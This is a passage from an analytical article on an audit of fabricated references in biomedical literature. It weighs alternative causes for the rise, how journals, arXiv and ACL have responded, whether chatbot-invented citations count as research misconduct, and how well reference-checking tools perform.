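A shift between journals has more potential, because one publisher's rate was more than fourteen times that of the most selective journals. Suppose that a group of high-rate journals had fourteen times the rate of all the others. If their share of the archive was *s*, the average rate, taking the other journals' rate as 1, would be:

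average = 14s + (1 − s) = 1 + 13s

If the group had grown from 10% of the papers to 20%, the average would have risen from 2.3 to 3.6, an increase of 57%. Doubling the average would require the group to grow from 10% to 28%. New journals could have shifted the mix in this direction, but the archive's growth figures show no sign of so large a turnover. A change in which journals PubMed Central holds also wouldn't explain the increase in fabricated references on the three preprint servers. The audit team could check this explanation by calculating the rise only for journals that were in the archive throughout.

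### Changes in how references get PubMed IDs

The audit could detect a fabricated reference only if it had a real paper's PubMed ID. The measured rate would therefore have risen if a larger share of fabricated references had received such an ID, even if fabrication had not become more common.

Publishers' software can attach an ID to a reference without checking its title. According to Inera's *PubMed Linking* page, the company's editing program sends all journal references to PubMed's batch citation checker. The National Library of Medicine's Batch Citation Matcher, described by Chan in the *NLM Technical Bulletin*, looks up an article by its journal, year, volume, first page and author, but not its title. However, the library rebuilt this tool in 2021, so it did not introduce title-free matching in 2024.

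A later change is more worrying. PubMed Central also matches references to PubMed records itself, and its handbook said it kept the results in a separate database. In March 2025 the National Library of Medicine announced that, from April, article files from eFetch, a service that programs use to download articles, would include any PubMed IDs the archive had attached to references during processing. If the Lancet team downloaded its papers through eFetch, some of the IDs came from the archive's own matching.

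The effect on the rise depends on which articles received the added IDs. If the archive added them to all its articles, and the team downloaded everything afterwards, the audit would have caught more fabricated references from every year, and the twelvefold figure would still be about right. If only newly processed articles had them, the rate would have jumped artificially from April 2025. But the rate had been climbing since mid-2024, so the added IDs could explain part of the later growth but not the start of the rise. There is also no sign that the number of IDs increased dramatically. About 77% of the references in the audit had one, close to the 76% that Hsiao and Torvik found for in-text citations in 2019. Calculating the share for each month of the audit would show whether it jumped.

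Language models could have made the software match invented references to real articles more often. A person who invents a source may leave out the volume and page, which leaves the software few details to match. A model usually fills in every field, so the software has more chances to find a real article that fits. This would exaggerate the growth, but only if models had replaced people as the main source of fabricated citations.

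### New papers, false entries and Google Scholar

Indexes take time to list new publications, so an audit that searches for titles could misclassify a very recent paper as fabricated. These errors would be most common in the latest months of the data, where the rate is highest.

The Lancet audit is partly protected against mistaking new papers for fabricated ones, because it doesn't run the title search on a new paper cited under its correct PubMed ID. The false references in the team's main example are also dated 2023 and 2024, so the databases had had at least a year to list them.

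Zhao and colleagues do not use IDs, so indexing delays could distort their estimate more. To check it, they had eight students search for 100 unmatched references per archive from the third quarter of 2025. The share that did not exist broadly agreed with the statistical estimate. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points either way, which is small enough to show that slow indexing did not produce most of the excess. They also excluded from their PubMed Central sample references to journals that had appeared fewer than ten times before 2023, so new or obscure journals missing from the indexes cannot explain the increase there.

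Google Scholar has the opposite fault, because it lists some non-existent works that other papers cite. One is Elsevier's sample article, which had 1,180 citations there by November 2020, according to a blog at Rutgers (2020). That article would count as genuine even under the rule used by Zhao and colleagues, which requires at least three mentions. Without such a threshold, a false reference in a single paper could create a Google Scholar entry that then appeared to confirm it.

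These entries could bias the measured rise in either direction. Because they have multiplied since 2024, the true rise may be steeper than the measured one. But a false reference from early 2023 had up to three years to appear in Google Scholar before the audit team searched for it, while one from January 2026 had only weeks. More of the older false references may therefore be hidden, which would exaggerate the rise. To account for the whole rise, this effect would have to hide 93% of the fabricated references from 2023 and none of those from early 2026. It should also have produced a gradual increase through 2023, because papers from December had been online for nearly a year less than those from January, but the audit found that the rate stayed flat that year.

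### Ranking the alternatives

The table starts from the 2023 rate of about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers and shows what the rate could have reached by the end of 2025 under each explanation, without language models. The audit measured a rate of 51.3. The assumptions are illustrative and mostly generous, so the order matters more than the exact figures.

| Explanation | Assumption | Rate it could produce alone |
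|---|---|---|
| Paper mills using their old methods | Mills caused every case in 2023, and their output tripled | 12 |
| More references with PubMed IDs | The audit became twice as likely to catch a fabricated reference | 8 |
| A different mix of journals | High-rate journals went from 10% to 20% of papers | 6.3 |
| Slow indexing | False alarms, about 1.5 per 10,000, became twice as common | 5.5 |
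| More copying of existing false references | Average copies per false reference rose from 0 to 0.2 | 5 |
| Ordinary carelessness | No change | 4 |

Growth in Google Scholar's false entries is not in the table, because by itself it would lower the measured rate.

Several of these changes could have happened together. If mill output tripled and the audit became twice as likely to catch a fabricated reference, the rate would have reached 24, nearly half the rate the team measured. Adding the change in journals would partly double-count, because papers from mills are one reason some journals have high rates. The change in the second row cannot explain the rise that Zhao and colleagues found without using PubMed IDs.

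The table also omits paper mills that write with language models, because their false references would still have come from language models, so these mills are not a separate cause. They could have produced any share of the additional references, even all of them. The audit's figures do not distinguish their papers from those of honest authors who trusted a chatbot.

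## What journals have done, and why the cause matters

An editor who finds a fabricated reference in a published paper has to work out how it got there, though the reference itself can look the same whatever the cause. If the author accepted a chatbot's suggestion without looking it up, the fault is carelessness, and a correction may be enough. If the author knowingly invented the source, it is fraud, and the editor has reason to doubt the rest of the paper. If a paper mill wrote the manuscript, the data may be invented too, and correcting the references would only make a worthless paper look more reliable.

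The guidance available to journals is clearest on paper mills. COPE, the Committee on Publication Ethics, revised its advice on retraction in 2025. According to *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, an article from the publishers' association ALPSP, retraction is now appropriate where fake reviewers, paper mills or citation manipulation compromised the publication process. A reference invented by a chatbot does not clearly fall under any of these. Citation manipulation usually means adding references to raise somebody's citation count, which a reference to a non-existent paper is unlikely to do.

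### The recommendations and the 98.4%

Topaz's team made four recommendations, according to CIDRAP. Publishers should check references automatically before peer review. They should also screen papers they have already published, and issue corrections or retractions where fabricated references compromise the conclusions. Indexing services should add information about reference reliability to each paper's record, so that later users see it. Finally, research integrity databases should give fabricated references their own category.

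None of these steps requires knowing where a reference came from. A separate category would let a database record a fabricated reference without anyone judging the author's intentions. Screening old papers would be worthwhile even if language models stopped inventing references, because, as Topaz told Retraction Watch, the references already in print do not go away when AI improves.

At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers, or all but about 45. (CBS News slightly overstates this by reporting that none had been dealt with.) Most publishers probably didn't know about the fabricated references until the audit found them, so the figure doesn't necessarily show negligence. They also had little time to act, because about three-quarters of the affected papers came out in 2025 or the first weeks of 2026, and the audit ended in February.

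Journals' responses once they know about a fabricated citation are a better test, and the record is mixed. The journal that published the Hong Kong fertility paper retracted it within about two months, though it had at first defended the conclusions. Retraction Watch reported in November 2026 that, after a year, a pharmaceutical journal had still not updated a paper citing a non-existent *Nature* article attributed to Ivan Oransky. If Topaz's team repeated their count now, they would learn how many publishers have acted since the audit.

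### Have fabricated references reached clinical guidelines?

The team worries most about patients. Peltonen warns in the University of Eastern Finland statement that if fabricated references enter the evidence used to write guidelines, errors can reach patient care unnoticed.

Columbia Nursing quotes Topaz as saying that some of the false references in the urinary-diversion paper already appear in systematic reviews that inform care. In MedPage Today's *'Tip of the Iceberg'* (2026), he said that his team's further analysis was finding fabricated citations in systematic reviews and clinical guidelines. Neither account names a review or guideline, so others cannot yet check the claim.

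There is better evidence that guidelines cite papers from paper mills, a problem Topaz also mentioned to Fortune (2026). Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers on which at least one author listed an affiliation with the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network, a suspected paper mill. Patents, guidelines and policy documents frequently cite these papers. But the papers exist, so citing them is a different problem from citing a paper that nobody wrote.

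The nearest documented case is a review of thimerosal, a vaccine preservative, that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) posted in June 2025. Lyn Redwood, a former leader of an anti-vaccine group, was due to present it to the agency's outside vaccine advisers. Reuters' *US CDC vaccine presentation cites study that does not exist, author says* reports that the review cited a 2008 paper in *Neurotoxicology* on the preservative's long-term effects on the brain, and that the scientist listed as its author said it did not exist. CNN's *Presentation for CDC advisers appears to cite nonexistent study* (2025) reports that Redwood's slides used the supposed study as evidence from animals. The problem was discovered before the advisers met. The document was not a guideline, and it is unclear who or what invented the reference.

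A non-existent study cannot easily get into the pooled results, the most important part of a systematic review, because somebody would also have to invent results to extract. It could more easily be cited in the review's introduction or discussion, in support of a claim that guideline writers then repeat. The harm depends on whether that claim is true.

Many affected papers may also have few readers. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article points out that one of the ten references in the Lancet letter is an affected paper that nobody had cited before.

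### Retract or correct?

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, wrote a commentary to accompany the letter. They argue that authors are responsible for the whole paper, including its references. They call a fabricated reference "consistent with research misconduct", according to MedPage Today, and say journals should retract any paper that contains one. They hope retractions would make other authors check their references more carefully.

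An editor can apply this rule without finding out how the reference got there, but it is severe, since most affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. It would also punish some authors wrongly if journals relied on the audit's list, because about 364 of the flagged references are false alarms. In the worst case, where each false alarm is the only flagged reference in its paper, about one flagged paper in eight would contain no fabricated references. Someone therefore has to check each flagged reference by hand before a journal retracts anything.

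David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), told Retraction Watch that the decision should depend on how far the reference supports the paper's results. Topaz similarly would retract a paper if the false references were central to its conclusions, and gave the paper with 18 false references out of 30 as an example. He considers an open correction more proportionate when only one or two incidental references are false.

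One commenter there, who reviews papers, calls this nonsense, arguing that a fabricated reference proves the authors have not read what they cite. That is usually a fair inference, but the *PNAS* commentary is a possible exception, because its authors may have read the papers whose identifiers they gave to Copilot.

Publishers have mostly adopted something closer to Resnik's position. When a manuscript has doubtful references, Taylor & Francis returns it to its authors, and usually rejects it if those references make up more than a small proportion of the list or damage the paper as a whole. PLOS does not automatically treat fabricated references as misconduct. Its head of publication ethics, Renee Hoch, said that misconduct involves intent and that institutions, not journals, have to judge it.

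Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the audit "simplistic" because it counts every fabricated reference equally. Some references support a paper's conclusion, while others only provide background in its introduction. He is right that the total of 4,046 is therefore a poor measure of harm. But his objection doesn't affect the size of the rise or the question of what caused it. The team could address much of the objection by randomly sampling a few hundred of the fabricated references, reading the sentences that cite them, and recording how many of the papers' conclusions depend on them.

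### When a hallucinated reference is misconduct

Hosseini's objection comes from an argument he made with Resnik two months before the audit appeared. In *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, Resnik and Hosseini (2026) examine how US federal rules apply to references that a language model invented. They had previously believed that such references could not be misconduct, but changed their minds.

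The federal definition of research misconduct, which dates from 2000, covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. Fabrication means making up data or results and recording or reporting them. Honest error does not count. To prove misconduct, an institution must show that the researcher departed significantly from accepted practice and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The evidence has to make this more likely than not.

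Resnik and Hosseini first argue that references are sometimes research data, using a US government definition of such data as factual material needed to validate findings. Most references don't meet this definition because they give credit, supply background or justify a method. But in a review article or a statistical study of publications, the cited papers are the material under study. If a review found a side effect of a drug in five of 100 articles, and a chatbot had invented all five, the review's authors would have made up data.

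Whether a fabricated citation counts as misconduct also depends on the researcher's state of mind. Since 2024 the US Public Health Service has defined recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Resnik and Hosseini argue that a researcher who uses a language model without checking its output is reckless, because these models are well known to invent references.

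The first two rows below are their own conclusions, and the other three apply the same reasoning to further cases.

| Case | Does the reference work as data? | State of mind | Misconduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review counts studies that a chatbot invented, and nobody checked | Yes | Reckless | Yes, if proved |
| Unchecked chatbot reference in the background to a laboratory study | No | Reckless | No, but poor scholarship |
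| Review author checks every reference and misses one | Yes | Honest error | No |
| Review author knowingly invents a study | Yes | Intentional | Yes |
| Author knowingly invents a source for a background remark | No | Intentional | Probably not as fabrication |

Under the federal definition, failing to check a chatbot's output can be misconduct in a review, while deliberately inventing a source for an introduction may not be. The definition therefore doesn't separate careless cases from fraudulent ones. Most people would find the result for the invented source hard to accept, which is a reason to doubt that the definition is a good guide to how journals should respond.

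Resnik and Hosseini admit that their reading is novel and that the people who wrote the rules were probably not thinking of chatbots. They respond to the worry that universities would be swamped with allegations by saying that they are not asking anyone to search old papers for culprits, and that only references serving as data would qualify. Misconduct would still be difficult to prove, and institutions have found it on recklessness alone in only a few cases.

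The recklessness argument also depends on the cause. An institution would have to show that the reference came from a language model, since an author who copied a false entry from Google Scholar was not ignoring the same well-known risk. Resnik and Hosseini think people rarely invent references themselves, and know of no reports of it. They may be right about recent papers, but hundreds of authors cited Elsevier's made-up sample article without help from AI.

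### New rules and penalties

*The Lancet* now checks manuscripts for unverifiable references on submission and again during editing, its deputy editor, Sabine Kleinert, told *National Business Daily* in July 2026. If the editors find inappropriate hallucinated references, they reject the paper, even if they had already accepted it. If the problem seems widespread, they may contact the authors' institution and suggest better training in the use of AI. Such training makes sense if the cause is carelessness, but it would do nothing about fraud. Kleinert also said that current tools cannot reliably recognise realistic AI-generated references, and called on journals to agree on what to do when they find one.

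The preprint server arXiv has a harsher penalty, a one-year ban for any author whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked output from a language model, such as hallucinated references. After the ban, according to Research Information, arXiv will take each of the author's papers only after a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted it. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, said such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper". Tay points out that Dietterich announced the penalty in a thread on X and not on a formal arXiv page. Times Higher Education covered it under the headline *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*.

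The arXiv rule is based on the assumption that a language model invented the reference. That will usually be a good guess in 2026, but the author may have copied the reference from elsewhere. In that case, the author would still deserve criticism for not checking it, but not for the reason arXiv gives.

During the final checks for its 2026 conference, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) found more than 100 accepted papers that cited non-existent work, and rejected them all. A program flagged the references and human experts confirmed that the works did not exist. In its statement, ACL applied the same rule "whether human-authored or LLM-generated", so it did not need to establish the cause. It later decided that the papers would have to go through the normal resubmission process.

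Medical editors' bodies have moved more slowly. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January, before the audit came out. Under its *Use of AI by Authors*, authors are responsible for whatever AI contributes and must provide full citations for quoted material, and failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct. The general principles in its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* also make people responsible for citing appropriate sources. Neither has a specific rule for references to nonexistent works. COPE discussed fabricated references at an online forum in June, according to AcademicJobs' *Understanding the COPE Forum and Its Focus on Citation Practices*.

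The JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, went further in August. According to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), the network's authors must no longer use AI to generate or format references, and should use a reference manager instead. They may still use AI to search the literature if they disclose this and verify the results. The rule would have forbidden the way Copilot was used for the *PNAS* commentary. It might not have prevented Topaz's mistake, because his false reference appeared while a chatbot was polishing his text, and authors may still have AI check their grammar without disclosing it. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) reports that the journals hold authors responsible for accuracy whether the content came from AI or from people.

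Bans on particular uses of AI rest on the assumption that language models are the main source of the problem. They also depend on authors being honest, and authors often don't disclose their use of AI. Most authors who use a chatbot to format references despite a ban will be caught only if the chatbot makes a mistake that somebody notices.

News accounts of the audit mention no commitment from the National Library of Medicine to add reference warnings to PubMed. Such warnings would help most with papers that journals correct slowly or quietly. Resnik and Hosseini note that some journals make "stealth corrections", changing a published paper without telling readers. If a journal silently replaced a fabricated reference, anyone who had already relied on the paper might never learn that the reference was fabricated.

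### What automatic checks can and cannot catch

A lookup tests only whether a work exists, so it can catch a fake reference made up by a chatbot or a forger, or a sample reference left over from a template. This makes it a good response even for those who doubt that language models caused the rise, but making it accurate is difficult.

In July 2026 Badalova and Mayr published a test of five checking tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked all the references by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong titles, mismatched authors, faulty DOIs and works they could not trace.

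| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem reference but flagged half of the genuine ones. At that rate, an editor checking a typical biomedical paper with 51 genuine references would get about 26 false warnings. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed nearly half of the problem references.

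The test is small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from one document, so the ranking could easily change with other papers. Two of the tools were built for computer science. HalluCiteChecker searches only databases of that literature, and HalRef is designed for PDFs in the ACL's layout. Badalova and Mayr attribute many of the errors to faulty extraction from PDFs and to gaps in the databases. Publishers could avoid some of these errors by asking for references in a structured form.

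The Lancet audit raised far fewer false alarms, with 364 among 97.1 million references, or about one in 267,000. It achieved this partly by ignoring any reference without a PubMed ID, and most fabricated references probably lack one. A journal can avoid that trade-off by asking the author about a flagged reference, which an auditor of old papers cannot easily do. Someone who has read a paper can usually send a link to it within minutes. Even a tool with many false alarms could therefore be useful, provided the journal checks with the author before rejecting a submission over a flag.

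Checking that a cited work exists also doesn't show whether it supports the claim it is cited for, and better software and databases would not change that. Resnik and Hosseini give the example of an author who cites Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* for the claim that ethical standards are important to scientific progress. Kuhn made no such claim, but only someone who knows or reads the book will notice, because every detail of the reference can be correct and a lookup will find the book.

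*Citation integrity in the AI era*, a paper on journals in gastroenterology and liver medicine, therefore divides reference checking into three layers: whether the cited work exists, whether the reference gives its details correctly, and whether the work supports the sentence that cites it. Software can largely handle the first two. A real study may fail the third check because it covered different patients, measured a different outcome or reached a weaker conclusion. Software can pick out suspicious cases, but an editor has to judge them. The paper suggests starting with references that affect treatment, such as those behind the choice of a cancer drug or the timing of a transplant.

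Hosseini told Retraction Watch that AI-generated citations which are inaccurate, biased or incomplete are a bigger problem than invented ones. Inaccurate citations are indeed more common in medicine as a whole. A 2025 meta-analysis by Baethge and Jergas, cited by Resnik and Hosseini, found that almost 17% of statements attributed to a source in medical publications were inaccurate. In about half of those, or roughly 8% of all such statements, the source did not support the claim at all. That rate is about 30 times Zhao and colleagues' estimate for fabricated references in PubMed Central. However, researchers were misreporting their sources long before they had chatbots, so the 17% cannot be blamed on AI.

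Checking only whether references exist could make this problem worse. An author whose invented reference fails the check may ask the chatbot for another until it names a real paper, and a paper mill could do the same automatically. The journal would then publish a reference to a real paper that nobody involved had read.
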